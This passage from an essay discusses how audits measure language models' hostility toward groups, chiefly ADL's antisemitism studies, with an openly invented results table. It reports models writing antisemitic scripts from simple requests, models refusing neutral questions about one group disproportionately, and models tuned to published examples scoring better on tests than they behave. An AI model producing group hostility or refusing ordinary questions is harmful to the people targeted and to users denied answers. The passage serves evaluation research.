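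ADL left refusals out of its averages. This matters because Llama declined to give a rating in 26% of cases and Gemini in only 1%. If Llama averaged 3.2 on a topic and refused 26% of the questions, for example, counting each refusal as the best score, 4, would raise its average to about 3.4, while counting each as a neutral 2.5 would lower it to about 3.0. Leaving out refusals probably does not explain Llama's poor result on the Holocaust, where it averaged 3.3 and most of the other models averaged 3.8 or 3.9. Even if it had refused 26% of those questions and every refusal counted as a 4, its average would have been only about 3.5.

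The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. ADL asked for "the most likely answer", which could have led a model to predict what most people would say. Adding a user's name lowered the average score from 3.57 to 3.4, and the score fell for Anglo-American, Arab and Jewish names alike, so the scores also depend on details unrelated to the statement. ADL calls the study exploratory and warns that its scoring scale may mix factual errors with prejudice.

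A larger audit followed in January 2026, when ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* announced an index based on more than 25,000 chats in 37 subcategories. The chats included survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. Human and AI evaluators assessed the answers. Swindle's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reports that Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

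Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford* reports that these scores depend on whether a model detected harmful or false theories and educated the user about them. They are therefore not hostility rates, and Grok's 21 does not mean that 79% of its answers were antisemitic. A model could lose points by summarising an antisemitic document accurately without adding a warning. The researchers also tried to imitate ordinary users rather than people seeking abuse, so the index does not measure how models respond to deliberate attempts to elicit hostility. Even so, some models wrote antisemitic video scripts in response to fairly simple requests.

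An even split of ADL's 25,000 chats would give each model about 4,200, but only 113 in each subcategory and 23 for each kind of interaction within it. The gap between Claude and Grok is far too large to be due to chance, but the one-point gap between DeepSeek and Gemini may well be. For one model in a single subcategory, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

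The results are also dated. ADL collected the answers between August and October 2025, and Gizmodo lists Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 among the tested models. Anthropic alone had since released Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 by July 2026. ADL warns that repeating the test could give different results.

Critics dispute how ADL defines antisemitism, mainly over its annual count of U.S. incidents. The Guardian (2024) reported that ADL promotes the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which treats some criticism of Israel, particularly anti-Zionism, as antisemitic. Experts questioned whether ADL's count mixes such criticism with antisemitism. The count includes verbal harassment and speeches on college campuses as well as hate crimes, according to Axios' *Assaults against U.S. Jews reach 46-year high* (2026).

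ADL says it is careful not to conflate general criticism of Israel with antisemitism, but it regards the vilification of Zionism as antisemitic. *Campus antisemitism really was that bad, and it peaked in 2024* (Crary, 2026) reports that 45% of the incidents ADL counted in 2025 related to Israel or Zionism. Aryeh Tuchman, who used to lead the ADL centre that produces the count, told Crary that ADL's approach reflects genuine concern for the safety of American Jews. He added that many people would disagree with it and that there should be room for other approaches.

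The dispute affects the chatbot audits because models did better on traditional accusations against Jews than on material ADL classes as anti-Zionist. A narrower definition of antisemitism would raise the models' scores and could change their ranking. In the 2025 report, GPT was the only model that did not show more bias on conspiracy theories about Jews than on others, yet it had the lowest score on bias against Israel. ADL partly answers the criticism by dividing the 2026 index into anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist material, which lets readers consider the anti-Jewish results separately.

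An audit of a single group can compare models, topics, languages and versions in more detail than an audit that has to cover 40 groups. But it cannot show concentration, meaning how much of a model's hostility falls on one group. If a model gives a bad answer to 20% of questions about Jews, its rate for Muslims might be 2%, 20% or 60%. ADL could measure this by asking the same models matched questions about several other groups and using the same evaluators. Even a small set of these questions would support a claim about relative targeting.

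### Rankings and offensive examples

Auditors have good reasons to publish how models treat each group. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues suggest that researchers could use these results to choose a model, for instance preferring Gemma to Llama 2 for a study about Muslims. ADL hopes companies, buyers and policymakers will use its index in a similar way.

A ranking of the groups is harder to justify. It presents small, uncertain differences as definite places, and it may encourage communities to compete over who suffers most. Developers may focus on the top group and neglect a lower-ranked one that the model attacks less often but more violently. People who want to produce hateful text could learn which groups a model most readily attacks. These problems don't justify hiding the rates. An auditor can list the groups alphabetically, with uncertainty intervals, and describe one as more targeted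 than another only where the data support it.

Without examples of hostile output, readers cannot judge what an auditor means by "hostile", and mistakes in the labels may go unnoticed. Readers found doubtful labels in the AE Studio test only because the company had published the answers. But every published example repeats the abuse, and reading large amounts of it can harm the people who check the labels. To avoid that harm, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues did not hire crowdworkers, though they did publish their 1,000 test sentences. Al Hasan and Biswas quote only short excerpts.

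Publicity can also lead to narrow repairs. Leidinger and Rogers describe how search engines spent years removing shocking suggestions after bad press, such as one that completed a question about whether Jews are evil. Similar suggestions about Muslims and other religious groups then disappeared too. Yet in their own test, they found no toxic stereotypes of Jews, while stereotypes of Muslims persisted. A model trained to handle the published examples may improve much more on a public test than in its overall behaviour.

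A reasonable compromise is to publish a few short examples at each level of severity, chosen by a rule the auditor set in advance, and to keep part of the test private for testing later versions of the model. Other researchers should be able to request the full outputs. Choosing the worst answers as examples misleads readers unless the auditor also reports how common they were.

### What developers disclose

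Developers are best placed to publish such figures because they can test models before release and have access to the training data. Many already publish system cards. In 2024, Leidinger and Rogers found that technical reports for new models seldom discussed bias, although those for earlier models such as GPT-3 had given scores on bias tests.

As with Claude Sonnet 5, the summaries in other Anthropic cards from 2026 cover bias too broadly to show which groups a model targets. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 perform similarly to earlier models on "bias and integrity", and describes Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. The contents list of a June 2026 card shows three parts in the bias section, on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ sorts its questions into categories such as religion and disability, so Anthropic could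 easily publish a breakdown by category. But a good score would not show which groups the model attacks after its safety tuning fails.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* covers tests of whether models refuse to produce disallowed content, including hateful content, and whether they resist attempts to get around their safety training. These tests come closer to measuring elicited hostility, but a combined score for disallowed content would still hide differences between groups.

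Outside reviewers have begun to assess system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google on how open and verifiable their reporting is. Reviewers could also ask developers for a table of results by group. Publishing one would take little work if the developer already has labelled answers about each group, and it need not reveal prompts the developer wants to keep private.

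### A model table

The table at the end of this section uses an invented audit to show how an auditor could present results. The auditor tested one version of a model in English in March 2026, using the default settings and four groups chosen beforehand. Each group was the subject of 1,000 different neutral questions and 500 harmful requests. Human reviewers checked enough answers to estimate how much hatred the judge model missed, and they found no false alarms.

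The model's hostility rate was five times as high for A as for B, with an interval of 2.6 to 9.8, or about 2.0 to 12 after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible comparisons. But the judge detected 90% of the hateful answers about A and only 60% of those about B. Correcting for this gives about 56 hateful answers about A and 17 about B, so the best estimate of the ratio is 3.3. The difference between C and D could easily be due to chance. The model was most hostile toward A and also refused far more neutral questions about A than about any other group.

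| Group | Hostile answers to 1,000 neutral questions | Of which severe | Hostility rate (95% interval) | Neutral questions refused | Harmful requests refused, of 500 | Hateful answers the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 5.0% (3.8% to 6.5%) | 120 | 460 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) | 15 | 310 | 60% |
| C | 22 | 5 | 2.2% (1.5% to 3.3%) | 40 | 420 | 85% |
| D | 18 | 9 | 1.8% (1.1% to 2.8%) | 30 | 395 | 80% |
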